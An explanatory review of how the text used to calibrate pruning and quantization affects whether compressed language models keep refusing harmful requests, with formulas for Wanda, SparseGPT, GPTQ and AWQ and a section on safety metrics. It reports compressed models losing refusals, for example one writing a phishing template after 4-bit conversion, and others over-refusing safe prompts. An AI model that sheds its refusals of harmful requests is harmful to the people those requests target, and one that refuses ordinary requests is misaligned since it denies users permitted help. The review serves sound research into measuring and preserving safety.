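# How calibration data affects the safety of compressed language models

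## What is a calibration set, and why could its contents affect safety?

A calibration set is a small collection of texts that engineers run through a language model while compressing it to make it smaller and cheaper to run. The compression software records what happens inside the model as it processes those texts, then uses the record to determine which parts of the model to remove and how coarsely to store the rest. Most calibration sets contain web pages or encyclopedia articles. Chat models also refuse some requests, such as a request to write a phishing email, but an encyclopedia article is unlikely to trigger a refusal. Compression guided by ordinary text might therefore keep the model fluent but cause it to refuse fewer of these requests.

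### Weights, activations and refusals

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers arranged in layers, which stay fixed once training ends. When the model reads a text, each layer combines its input with its weights and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, differ from text to text, so a football report produces different activations from a request for malware. The weights alone do not show which of them matter for which kind of text. A calibration set provides that information.

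Language models learn to refuse requests late in training. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, which doesn't reward refusal. Developers then train it on examples of the behaviour they want. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. In preference optimisation, each example pairs the request with two answers, and training makes the better one more likely. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compares the two approaches and reports how often models refuse benign prompts as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses every request is safe but has no practical use.

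Safety datasets can be small. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes safety training with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples, whose answers contained a bare refusal, a rationale for declining, or both. Models trained only on rationales made fewer false refusals at every dataset size. If a few hundred examples can change how often a model refuses, there is reason to suspect, though not proof, that refusal depends on fairly small changes to the weights, which later rounding or deletion could undo.

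### Three ways to shrink a model

Models are usually compressed to save memory. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each needs 16 gigabytes to load, but at 4 bits each it needs about 4, which an ordinary laptop can hold. *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) adds that the need for compression is greatest where computing power is scarce, as it often is for speakers of low-resource languages. Retraining a large model costs too much for most users, so the popular methods compress the finished model without retraining it.

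Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few permitted values. Two methods recur throughout this literature. GPTQ rounds the weights in groups and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far. AWQ finds the input channels with the largest average activations and scales up their weights before rounding, so that those weights lose less precision. Unlike GPTQ and AWQ, other schemes use no text and apply a fixed grid of values.

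Pruning sets weights to zero. The oldest method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights and needs no calibration set. Wanda, a newer method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activations that reach it. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes. Sparsity is the fraction of weights removed. At 50% sparsity, the zeros may fall anywhere or follow a pattern, such as two in every four weights, that graphics chips can use to run faster. Depth pruning removes whole layers.

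Expert compression applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer holds many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This saves computation but not memory, because every expert has to stay loaded (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AIMER*). Engineers therefore delete experts or merge similar ones. Most methods rank the experts by how often or how strongly the calibration text activates them. Liu and colleagues propose a score computed from the weights alone, partly because they distrust rankings that depend on calibration text. When they pruned half the experts of one model with an existing method, changing only the amount of web text in the calibration set significantly changed the results on half of their benchmarks.

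### What goes into a calibration set

*On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) describes the conventional calibration set as 128 random, unlabeled passages of 2,048 tokens each, or 262,144 tokens in total. For AWQ, Chimoto and colleagues follow the original choice of 512 passages of 512 tokens, which gives the same total. *OMP-MoE* (2026), a method for expert pruning, also uses that many tokens, in 64 blocks of 4,096. Some experiments on experts use far more, such as those of Liu and colleagues, who gave their text-based baselines 4.2 million tokens.

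Most calibration text comes from three sources. C4, a filtered collection of web pages, is the default for GPTQ and most pruning methods, as *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) notes. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles that human editors have marked as good or featured. The Pile, a large mixed corpus, is the default for AWQ, although its distributors withdrew it over copyright. How the text is prepared also matters. *OMP-MoE* uses raw passages without the chat template that separates the user's turns from the assistant's, so the model is never calibrated on text formatted as a reply to a user.

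The word "calibration" also has two meanings unrelated to the texts that guide compression. In the more common sense, a forecaster's probabilities are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and researchers apply the same standard to language models. Safety papers also use the word for how readily a system refuses requests. *RISA* (2026) deals with "refusal calibration", the tuning of the threshold at which a system declines a request.

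### Composition and general ability

Williams and Aletras ran the first extensive test of whether the choice of calibration text matters, and found that it affected pruning much more than quantization. The designers of these methods had assumed for some years that the exact texts hardly mattered. The test covered nine models and four methods (GPTQ and SpQR for quantization, SparseGPT and Wanda for pruning), with ten calibration sets from each of five sources, and scored the resulting 1,800 compressed models on standard language tasks. When Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, was pruned with SparseGPT, its mean accuracy was 52.7% using news articles and 56.3% using RefinedWeb, a curated web corpus. With SpQR, the difference between sources was usually around 0.2 points.

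*Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) disputes even the smaller effect. It argues that most of the differences in that study lie within two standard deviations of each other, and that newer models have become robust to the choice of calibration data. This objection is somewhat convincing for quantization but harder to defend for heavy pruning.

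In *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models* (2024, for ICLR 2025), Ji, Xiang and colleagues chose DCLM-7B because its training data are public, which let them check how closely each calibration source resembled those data. They repeated each sampling twenty times. With Wanda pruning, the gap between the best and worst of four sources was below 0.1 points at low sparsity, 0.5 at 50% and 2.3 at 60%. Wikipedia was the cleanest text of the four, but it did worst and was the least similar to the training data. Increasing the number of Wikipedia samples from 64 to 2,048 changed the average by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. At 60% sparsity, calibrating on Wikipedia gave worse results than magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text.

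Those are averages over commonsense tests. He, Yin and colleagues, in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, published at NeurIPS 2025, asked instead which abilities survive. They compressed two 7-to-8-billion-weight chat models with calibration text on a single subject and scored each subject separately. Their accuracies for LLaMA3-8B, in percent, show the pattern:

| Calibration text | SparseGPT 50%: commonsense | SparseGPT 50%: math | SparseGPT 50%: code | AWQ 4-bit: commonsense | AWQ 4-bit: math | AWQ 4-bit: code |
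|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 41.85 | 19.18 | 15.34 | 65.26 | 36.46 | 38.71 |
| CommonsenseQA | 45.23 | 17.45 | 13.76 | 69.37 | 34.21 | 36.22 |
| MathQA | 39.62 | 23.56 | 14.21 | 64.15 | 41.85 | 35.89 |
| CodeQA | 38.95 | 16.82 | 19.28 | 63.92 | 33.42 | 44.62 |

Calibrating on text from a subject gives the best scores on that subject but lowers scores on others. Relative to the starting scores, the gains are larger under pruning than under quantization. Quantized models' scores also change, but studies disagree about this effect. *UniComp* (2026) found that calibrating on reasoning problems substantially helped pruned models but left quantized models' reasoning about the same, while one of the quantized models' commonsense scores fell from 79.55 to 54.57.

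At high sparsity, the choice of calibration text can have a large effect. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Calibrated on C4, the model kept 60.7% of its original general score but only 0.4% of its coding score. With an equal mix of general, commonsense, code and math text, also totaling 128 passages, it kept 59.7% of its general score and 52.3% of its coding score. The calibration strategies they compared differed by at most 2.85 points on a commonsense average, so that average alone would suggest that the text made little difference. The benefit of the mix depends on the pruning method, and under Wanda the model kept only 14.7% of its coding score. The result is directly relevant to refusals, which commonsense benchmarks do not measure either.

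Calibration data has a similar effect on experts. In *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), calibrating on conversations about natural photographs produced pruned models that read charts badly, because experts that specialise in charts had seldom fired during calibration and so received low scores. With a broader mix of calibration data, one model recovered 13.9 points on a chart benchmark without meaningfully worsening its other results. Changing which experts are selected doesn't always matter this much. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the subject of the calibration data replaced 22 to 30% of the selected experts, but swaps of about that size moved final accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. That method trains the smaller model after pruning, which may well repair much of the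 difference.

A model can also write its own calibration text. In *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) prompted each model with only the marker that opens a document and used its output as the calibration set. This matched or beat the other synthetic sets in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method. Results against real web text were more mixed. With SparseGPT, the self-written text scored higher than C4 on Phi-2 (56.4% against 54.3%) but lower on Llama 3.1 8B (53.8% against 54.8%). Ji and colleagues had the model continue short openings from real documents and gained up to 2.68 points over using the documents themselves. For models that reason at length before they answer, *Think Before You Prune* (2025) finds that the model's own reasoning text works best, provided the thinking is kept in the text.

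Both groups that used free-running text measured general language ability, not refusals. Text that a model generates without a prompt should resemble its pre-training data, and would then contain about as few refusals as C4. Prompting the model with harmful requests would produce a different calibration set, one that includes the model's own refusals.

### Two hypotheses about refusal

The main hypothesis is that compression can damage safety in the same way. General text contains few refusals, so a method that preserves the model's behaviour on that text does not specifically protect the weights or experts that refusal depends on. It may remove them, much as the pruned models above lost ability on code or charts. If so, adding safety examples (typically harmful requests followed by refusals) to the calibration set should protect refusal. The claim that general text contains few refusals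 is inferred from the kind of text in C4 and WikiText, not from a count, but it seems a reasonable assumption.

The hypothesis also requires that refusal depend at least partly on weights that do not score as important on ordinary text. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) builds a repair method on this idea for models that handle images and text. The method scores each neuron on a safety set and on a utility set, and prunes by the utility score. It then restores neurons that ranked high for safety but fell outside the protected group, which can happen only if the two rankings differ.

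The rival hypothesis is that compression damages refusal whatever calibration text is used, because rounding and deletion disturb a delicate behaviour. The best evidence for it comes from methods that use no text. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a model that refused to write a phishing template at full precision but wrote it after conversion to NF4, a 4-bit format with a fixed grid of values and no calibration set. This single example shows only that the damage can occur without calibration text. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) is more systematic but measures answer quality, not refusal. In it, a 3-bit quantizer that used no data harmed some kinds of task up to four times as much as others, so uneven damage is not by itself evidence that the calibration set caused it.

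Pruning can make a model refuse far fewer unsafe prompts. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), small models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts before layers were removed, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. Comparing pruned with unpruned models doesn't show how much of this drop a different calibration text would have prevented.

*On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to a test because it changes the calibration text. With 1,000 worked mathematics problems instead of C4, GPTQ and AWQ produced the same link between lost reasoning ability and drifting safety. This is evidence against C4 in particular being the cause. It doesn't refute the main hypothesis, which predicts a benefit from safety examples, because worked mathematics contains no more refusals than C4.

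The two accounts may both be partly right, in which case the question is how much each explains. Answering it requires an experiment that holds the model, the compression method and the degree of compression fixed, varies the share of safety examples in the calibration set, and counts refusals afterwards. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set up a comparison of this kind for Wanda, with harmful instructions as one calibration set and utility data as the other. Judging by the work on general ability, any benefit from safety examples should be easiest to find in heavily pruned models and hardest in 4-bit quantized ones.

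## How does calibration text decide which parts of a model are kept?

Wanda, SparseGPT, GPTQ and AWQ all compress a model one layer at a time, and all four try to keep each layer's output on the calibration text close to what it was before. They work on linear layers, which hold nearly all the weights. A linear layer takes a list of input activations, one for each input channel, and computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the products. Write W for the table of weights, with a row for each output and a column for each input channel, and X for the activations that reach the layer while the model reads the calibration text. The layer's output is then WX, and Williams and Aletras describe the shared problem as choosing compressed weights Ŵ that minimise

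‖WX − ŴX‖²

This is the squared difference between the old and new outputs, summed over every output and every token of calibration text. Pruning limits how many entries of Ŵ can be nonzero, while quantization limits the values they can take.

The calibration text enters this expression only through X. The target, WX, comes from the original model, so the text needs no labels such as "safe" or "unsafe". An input channel that is inactive on the calibration text adds nothing to the sum. A method can therefore delete that channel's weights or round them badly without increasing the measured error, even if the channel is very active on other kinds of text.

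### Wanda

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, motivate Wanda with an output that has only two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, one of which has to go. Magnitude pruning always removes the smaller weight. That is a mistake if the smaller weight has a much larger input, and in language models above roughly 6 billion weights a few channels carry activations about 100 times larger than is typical. Wanda therefore multiplies the two sizes:

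score of wⱼ = |wⱼ| × ‖xⱼ‖

To get ‖xⱼ‖, the software squares the activation of channel j at every token of the calibration set, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

Wanda prunes one layer at a time, starting with the first. It computes the norm of each input channel, scores all the weights, and sets the lowest-scoring weights in each row to zero, for example the lower half at 50% sparsity. It then runs the calibration text through the pruned layer to get the inputs for the next one. The surviving weights keep their original values. For LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, Sun and colleagues report a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) of 7.26 with Wanda and 17.29 with magnitude pruning, against 5.68 for the unpruned model.

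Calibration text affects which weights Wanda keeps only because Wanda ranks weights within each row, where weights on busy channels can outrank weights on quiet ones. All the weights in a column share the same input, so if Wanda ranked weights within columns, ‖xⱼ‖ would cancel out and only the weights' sizes would matter. Sun and colleagues tried ranking within columns with the scores of magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda, and all three gave the same perplexity, 8.86.

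### SparseGPT

Wanda treats every channel separately, but channels often rise and fall together. If two channels carry nearly the same information, a model can lose the weight on one of them and make up for it by adjusting the weight on the other. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, use this. Their method builds a table H from the calibration activations, with a row and a column for each input channel. (H is XXᵀ in the notation above, and XᵀX for authors who put tokens in rows.) Each diagonal entry of H is the squared norm ‖xⱼ‖² from Wanda's score. The other entries record how strongly two channels move together. The cost of removing a weight is

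cost of removing wⱼ = wⱼ² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H and [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ is its j-th diagonal entry. One divided by that entry is the part of channel j's squared activation that the other channels can't predict. A large weight on a busy channel can therefore be cheap to remove, provided other channels duplicate it.

After removing a weight, SparseGPT corrects the others in the row by adding

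−(wⱼ / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ) × (column j of H⁻¹)

Doing this exactly for every row would take far too long on a large model, so the method approximates it. It moves through the columns in a fixed order, corrects only weights in columns it has not reached yet, and chooses which weights to remove one block of 128 columns at a time.

Sun and colleagues show that the two pruning methods are closely related. If one ignores the off-diagonal entries of H and a small constant that SparseGPT adds for numerical stability, [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ becomes 1/‖xⱼ‖² and the cost becomes wⱼ²‖xⱼ‖², the square of Wanda's score. Calibration text affects SparseGPT in more ways than it affects Wanda, because it also determines which channels count as duplicates and how the surviving weights change. This may be part of why the source of the text affected SparseGPT's accuracy more than Wanda's in the experiments of Williams and Aletras.

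### GPTQ, AWQ and importance matrices

GPTQ applies the same mathematics to rounding. In Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, the cost of rounding a weight is

(wⱼ − round(wⱼ))² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

and the correction to the remaining weights is the one SparseGPT uses, with the rounding error in place of the whole weight. An older method picked the cheapest weight to round at each step. GPTQ instead rounds whole columns in a fixed order, which the designers found to work about as well on large layers.

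In the basic version of GPTQ, the smallest and largest weights in each row set the permitted values before any calibration text is used. The text affects only how rounding errors carry over to later weights, and therefore which permitted values those weights are rounded to. It can't cause GPTQ to delete a channel's weights. This fits the finding that the text's composition matters less for 4-bit quantization than for pruning. These error corrections matter more at lower bit widths. On OPT-175B, which had an original perplexity of 8.34, plain rounding raised perplexity to 10.54 at 4 bits, while GPTQ raised it to 8.37. At 3 bits, plain rounding raised it to about 7,300 and GPTQ to 8.68. This suggests that the choice of text matters more at 3 bits than at 4, but these figures come from a single kind of text, so they aren't a test of that.

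AWQ uses only activation sizes to decide which channels to protect. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Leaving the 1% of channels with the largest activations unrounded brought perplexity down to 11.39. Choosing the 1% with the largest weights instead gave 22.37, and choosing 1% at random gave 24.23.

Storing a few channels at a different precision is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects them by scaling. It multiplies the weights of channel j by a factor sⱼ before rounding and divides the channel's activations by the same factor, which cancels out apart from the rounding error. The gap between permitted values depends on the largest weight in a group and usually stays the same when a single channel grows. The error on the scaled channel then shrinks to about 1/sⱼ of what it was. The factors follow the formula

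sⱼ = (average of |xⱼ|)^α

and the software searches a grid of 20 values for α, between 0 and 1, for the one that gives the smallest output error on the calibration text. Larger factors aren't always better, because they can raise the largest weight in a group and so coarsen the rounding of all the others. Doubling the 1% of channels with the largest activations gave a perplexity of 11.92, and multiplying them by four gave 12.36.

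Lin and colleagues argue that AWQ is hard to overfit to its calibration set because it uses only averages from that set. They calibrated a 3-bit OPT-6.7B on either medical abstracts or company emails and tested it on both. Calibrating on one kind of text and testing on the other raised perplexity by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ. This is decent evidence that AWQ is less sensitive to the choice of calibration text, but it comes from one older model and relies on perplexity, which measures text prediction and might not reflect a loss of refusals at all.

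The open-source program llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, has a similar feature called an importance matrix. A separate tool runs text the user chooses through the model and records each input channel's average squared activation. When the quantizer picks the scale for a block of weights, it counts rounding errors more heavily on channels with high values. These values are the squared norms from Wanda's score, used here to guide rounding.

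### Mixing in safety text

The designers of these methods chose general text for reasons unrelated to safety. Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on random web passages so that the model would see nothing related to the benchmarks before testing, and Frantar and Alistarh did the same for SparseGPT. Sun and colleagues reused SparseGPT's passages to make the comparison fair. Lin and colleagues took theirs from the Pile to avoid favouring any task. Frantar and colleagues did say in their ethics statement that someone should study how compression affects bias.

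Suppose now that a share p of the tokens in a calibration set comes from safety examples and the rest from general text. Averaged over all tokens, the squared activation of a channel is

mean of xⱼ² = (1 − p) × (mean on general text) + p × (mean on safety text)

and the whole table H mixes in the same way:

H = (1 − p) × H(general) + p × H(safety)

Using averages instead of sums doesn't change Wanda's ranking, because averaging divides every squared norm by the same number of tokens. The equations are exact for the first layer. They are only approximate for deeper layers, because the inputs to those layers come from layers that the method has already pruned or rounded, and how it changed them also depends on p.

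In a constructed example, Wanda has to remove two weights from a row of four. The third channel is nearly inactive on general text but very active on safety text.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Wanda keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weight | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | |
| Activation size, general text | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| Activation size, safety text | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | |
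| Score at p = 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 1 and 2 |
| Score at p = 10% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 1 and 2 |
| Score at p = 20% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 1 and 3 |
| Score at p = 100% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 1 and 3 |

With general text alone, the third weight has the lowest score and Wanda removes it. It survives once its score exceeds that of the second weight. In squared scores, this means

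0.09 × (0.04 + 15.96p) > 0.16 × (1.44 − 0.44p)

which holds when p is above about 15%. Magnitude pruning would keep the first and fourth weights whatever the text.

When Wanda keeps the third weight, it removes the second one instead. If the channels vary independently around zero, this change lowers the squared output error per token from 1.51 to 0.23 on safety text but raises it from 0.08 to 0.30 on general text. Adding safety examples to a calibration set can therefore reduce the model's general ability somewhat at a fixed sparsity.

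The change is also abrupt. Below a 15% share, safety examples alter the scores but not which weights survive, and adding more above 15% doesn't change this row's surviving weights any further. A real layer has thousands of rows, each with its own threshold, so the overall effect is probably smoother. Still, an experiment that compares only a pure general set with a pure safety set can't show where most of the change happens. The threshold also depends on sparsity. If Wanda removed only one of the four weights, the third would survive once safety examples made up about 5% of the set, and if it removed three, the required share would be about 17%.

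Squaring increases the influence of rare but strong activations. Sun and colleagues also tried norms that don't use squares, including the sum of absolute values, and found that squares tended to work better. If we treat the activation sizes in the example as plain averages and mix them directly, safety text must make up about 34% of the calibration data for the third weight to survive. AWQ's scaling factors do use plain averages, so a small share of safety text affects them less. At p = 15%, the third channel's average activation rises from 0.2 to 0.77. With α at 0.5, its scaling factor roughly doubles and its rounding error roughly halves. The importance-matrix entry for the same channel, which is an average of squares, would rise about sixtyfold, from 0.04 to 2.43.

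SparseGPT and GPTQ are harder to predict, because the inverse of a mixture isn't the mixture of the inverses. For example, suppose two channels, a and b, each have a weight of 0.5. On general text both channels always have the value 1, so the output is 1. SparseGPT can remove b's weight, raise a's to 1.0 and reproduce that output exactly. But if only b is active on safety text, the output there drops from 0.5 to zero. If 10% of the calibration tokens come from safety text instead, and we ignore the fixed order of columns, removing b's weight adds 0.025 in squared error per token and removing a's adds 0.0225. SparseGPT therefore keeps b's weight and raises it to 0.95. This changes the output from 1 to 0.95 on general text and from 0.5 to 0.95 on safety text. A modest share of safety text can thus preserve a weight that safety text needs, but leave it with a value that mostly suits general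 text.

These examples assume, as the main hypothesis does, that refusal depends on channels that general text barely activates. The four methods also weight all output error equally, so they give no extra protection to a small signal with a large effect on behaviour. Frantar and Alistarh describe SparseGPT as entirely local, meaning that it preserves each layer's output without information about how later layers use it. Even a calibration set of only safety examples might therefore fail to protect refusal.

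### Counting tokens instead of examples

The share p is measured in tokens, and safety examples are often short. Suppose an engineer builds a set from 64 web passages of 2,048 tokens and 64 refusal exchanges of 100 tokens. Half of the examples concern safety, but they contain only 6,400 of the 137,472 tokens, so p is about 4.7%. In the four-weight example, Wanda would still remove the third weight. With the same 64 web passages, the engineer would need more than 230 such exchanges to raise p above 15%. The engineer can avoid this problem by joining short exchanges end to end until they fill a full passage, so that the share of passages matches the share of tokens.

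The useful part of an example may be shorter still. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* looks for the direction in a model's activations that drives refusal. In the two original chat models, it finds this direction at the last or fifth-from-last token of the prompt. If the channels that matter for refusal are active mainly near those tokens, each exchange contributes only a few relevant tokens, and the rest dilute them. No experiment described so far has tested this, but the possibility is a reason to be wary of reports that give only the number of safety examples.

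The share of calibration text that strongly activates a part of the model may matter less than whether any of it does. *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) focuses on channels with unusually large activations. It counts a channel as covered if at least one calibration passage pushes it more than six standard deviations above the layer's mean. Its algorithm repeatedly adds the passage that covers the most important channels still uncovered. At 4 bits with 128 passages, models calibrated this way scored 1.2 to 1.5 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than models calibrated on randomly selected passages. For LLaMA-3-8B with AWQ, 64 chosen passages did as well as 256 random ones.

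Shihab and colleagues argue that if the calibration text doesn't produce a channel's large values, the quantizer sets too small a range and clips those values later. This explanation fits methods that store activations with few bits better than it fits AWQ and GPTQ, which leave activations at full precision. In those two methods, a missed channel more plausibly leads to larger rounding errors in its weights. Shihab and colleagues call their clipping model stylised and rely on experiments to link it to accuracy. They also question the claim that newer models have become robust to the choice of calibration data, arguing that it rests on averages across channels, which can hide large errors in a few of them.

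Coverage and share can both matter, because channels differ in how strongly they respond to a given kind of text. A channel that reaches 100 times its normal size at one token in a thousand adds about 10 to a mean square that would otherwise be about 1. A few passages are therefore enough to raise the importance of a channel this extreme, while the share of tokens should matter more for a channel that responds only moderately to safety text. Shihab and colleagues measured general ability, so it is still unknown which of these cases refusal resembles more.

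### Statistics and training signals

All the methods so far use the calibration text to collect statistics on the model's activations, then aim to reproduce the original model's outputs. If the text contains a harmful request followed by a helpful answer, Wanda records which channels are active while the model processes the exchange and protects the weights attached to them, but it does not train the model to give that answer.

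Other quantization methods train the model on their data, as in supervised fine-tuning, so the model learns to imitate the text. Refusals in the data teach it to refuse, and harmful answers teach it to comply, as a later section discusses. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies three such methods. AQLM fine-tunes the model after quantizing it, LLM-QAT trains all the weights during quantization, and QLoRA trains only a small set of added weights. The number of safety examples isn't comparable between these methods and Wanda, because a hundred refusals used for training act directly on what the model says, while in a Wanda run they only change some averages.

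Chen and colleagues list AWQ as needing no "assisting dataset", their term for a calibration dataset, and describe both GPTQ and AWQ as free of calibration data. But according to the original papers, both methods use activations from a small calibration set. The label is correct only in the sense that neither method fine-tunes the model. Chen and colleagues compared three datasets for the other methods but never changed AWQ's calibration text, so the single AWQ figure they repeat for all three is not evidence that AWQ is insensitive to its calibration set.

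The table below groups the methods by how they use calibration data. Frantar and colleagues describe LLM.int8() as rounding weights to the nearest permitted value and keeping a few outlier channels at higher precision, so it belongs in the first row. Methods that prune experts can belong in the first or second row, depending on whether they score experts from the weights alone or from activity on a text.

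| Role of the data | Method | What the text affects |
|---|---|---|
| None | Magnitude pruning, LLM.int8(), NF4 | Nothing during compression |
| Statistics | Wanda | Which weights become zero |
| Statistics | SparseGPT | Which weights become zero, and how the others change |
| Statistics | GPTQ | How rounding errors carry over to later weights |
| Statistics | AWQ | How finely each channel's weights are rounded |
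| Statistics | Importance matrix in llama.cpp | Which rounding errors count most |
| Training signal | AQLM with fine-tuning, LLM-QAT, QLoRA | What the model learns to say |

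## How is the safety of a compressed model measured?

Most researchers send the compressed model a list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. The share it answers is called the attack success rate (ASR), even when the requests are plain and use no tricks. AdvBench, the most common list, has 520 instructions that ask for things like malware, threats and misinformation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) uses the 320 direct requests from another list, HarmBench. Other tests add jailbreaks, which wrap a request in role-play or odd formatting to get past the model's refusals.

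### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The simplest method is phrase matching. Software searches each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and if it finds none, the answer counts as a successful attack. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a separate list of phrases for each model architecture. Phrase matching is easy to repeat, but it doesn't check whether an answer is harmful. An answer that apologises and then gives the instructions counts as a refusal, while a refusal in unusual words counts as a successful attack. Yi-1.5-9B sometimes writes "I can not" for "I cannot", so Xu and colleagues also had to compare text with the spaces removed when they matched phrases for that model.

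Compression can also damage a model so badly that it writes nonsense. Phrase matching counts nonsense as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase, even though nobody could use it to do harm. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other five. After heavy pruning, it refuses 60, gives usable help with five and writes nonsense for 35. Its ASR rises from 5% to 40%, but it gives no more harmful help than before. In an experiment on calibration data, this error could easily make a calibration set that only keeps the model fluent seem to protect its refusals.

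A trained classifier reads the request and the answer together. HarmBench includes one that judges whether an answer is malicious, while WildGuard, a model with 7 billion weights, judges whether an answer is a refusal. Nonsense is neither malicious nor a refusal, but Xu and colleagues counted it as refusal when they had two people label 200 answers. Their rule counted any usable harmful help as compliance, even if a warning came first. WildGuard matched the final human labels on 94% of the answers. Under this rule, a model that writes only nonsense would appear perfectly safe, which is the opposite of the weakness in phrase matching. It would be better to count nonsense separately.

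Graded scores try to capture how harmful an answer is. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers to AdvBench from 1 (harmless) to 5, and compared the average with two versions of ASR for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Version | ASR, phrase matching | ASR, HarmBench classifier | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.02 |
| 8-bit | 39.1% | 38.9% | 2.54 |
| 4-bit | 42.4% | 41.5% | 2.69 |

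The two ASR columns differ by less than a percentage point, so nonsensical responses probably explain little of the 4-bit result. The grades add almost no information here. If every successful attack had scored 5 and every refusal 1, the 4-bit average would have been 2.70. But these results are for a single model, and the measures could diverge much more after heavy pruning. The rise from 0.3% is also partly due to a change in decoding settings, discussed in a later section.

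Classifiers make mistakes too, especially when answers have a strange format. *UniComp* found that its harmfulness classifier had 91% agreement with human labels overall, but matched them on only 8 of 13 jailbreak prompts. One prompt asked for a reply in Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits and symbols. The model refused in Leetspeak, and the classifier marked the refusal as harmful. A compressed model's garbled text might cause similar errors even without a jailbreak.

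### Refusing harmless requests

A model can reach an attack success rate (ASR) of zero by refusing everything. Over-refusal tests check for this with harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, the best known, includes safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and unsafe requests with similar wording. The over-refusal rate is the share of safe requests that the model refuses.

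A test like this is needed when a calibration set contains many safety examples. Calibrating mostly on refusals could preserve the parts of a model that produce refusals better than the parts that tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The effect may be small, since methods like Wanda don't train the model on the refusals, but ASR can't detect it.

Compression can also increase both kinds of error at once. When Xu and colleagues cut the precision of one of Yi-1.5-9B's internal stores to 2 bits, the model refused 85.2% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 2.0%. It also answered 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. They conclude that the model had lost much of its ability to distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones.

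### UniComp's combined score

*UniComp* combines a jailbreak test, XSTest and a set of misuse requests into one safety score. It divides the compressed model's result on each test by the original model's result and averages the three ratios:

safety score = (100 / 3) × (J′/J + X′/X + M′/M)

J, X and M are the original model's results on the three tests, J′, X′ and M′ are the compressed model's, and higher results count as better. A score of 100 means that safety has held up on average. The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B show how much the average can hide:

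| Version | Jailbreak | XSTest | Misuse | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.97 | 57.00 | 86.97 | 100 |
| Wanda, 50% | 90.97 | 61.50 | 77.85 | 100.67 |
| Wanda, two in every four weights | 90.97 | 65.00 | 59.54 | 95.70 |

The first pruned model seems slightly safer than the original, although its refusal rate on misuse requests is about 9 points lower. The second model's rate is 27 points lower, yet it still scores 95.70. This is partly because the score averages refusal with over-refusal, so a model that refuses less of everything loses points on misuse but regains some on XSTest. The score also uses ratios, which magnify gains from a low starting point, so a 4.5-point rise on XSTest offsets three quarters of the 9-point fall on misuse.

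In the jailbreak results, three differently pruned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B all score exactly 90.97, and three differently compressed versions of Qwen-2.5-7B all score exactly 35.00. With 1,300 prompts, these ties are very unlikely to be chance, so either the table contains errors or the scoring is coarser than it looks. *UniComp* itself advises caution about absolute jailbreak rates because the classifier makes errors.

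These problems also weaken the evidence for one of its main findings, that safety scores are unrelated to how well compressed models keep their general abilities (a rank correlation of −0.04 across 17 combinations of model and method). The finding may be right, but noise in the safety scores would also bring the correlation closer to zero.

### Bias tests

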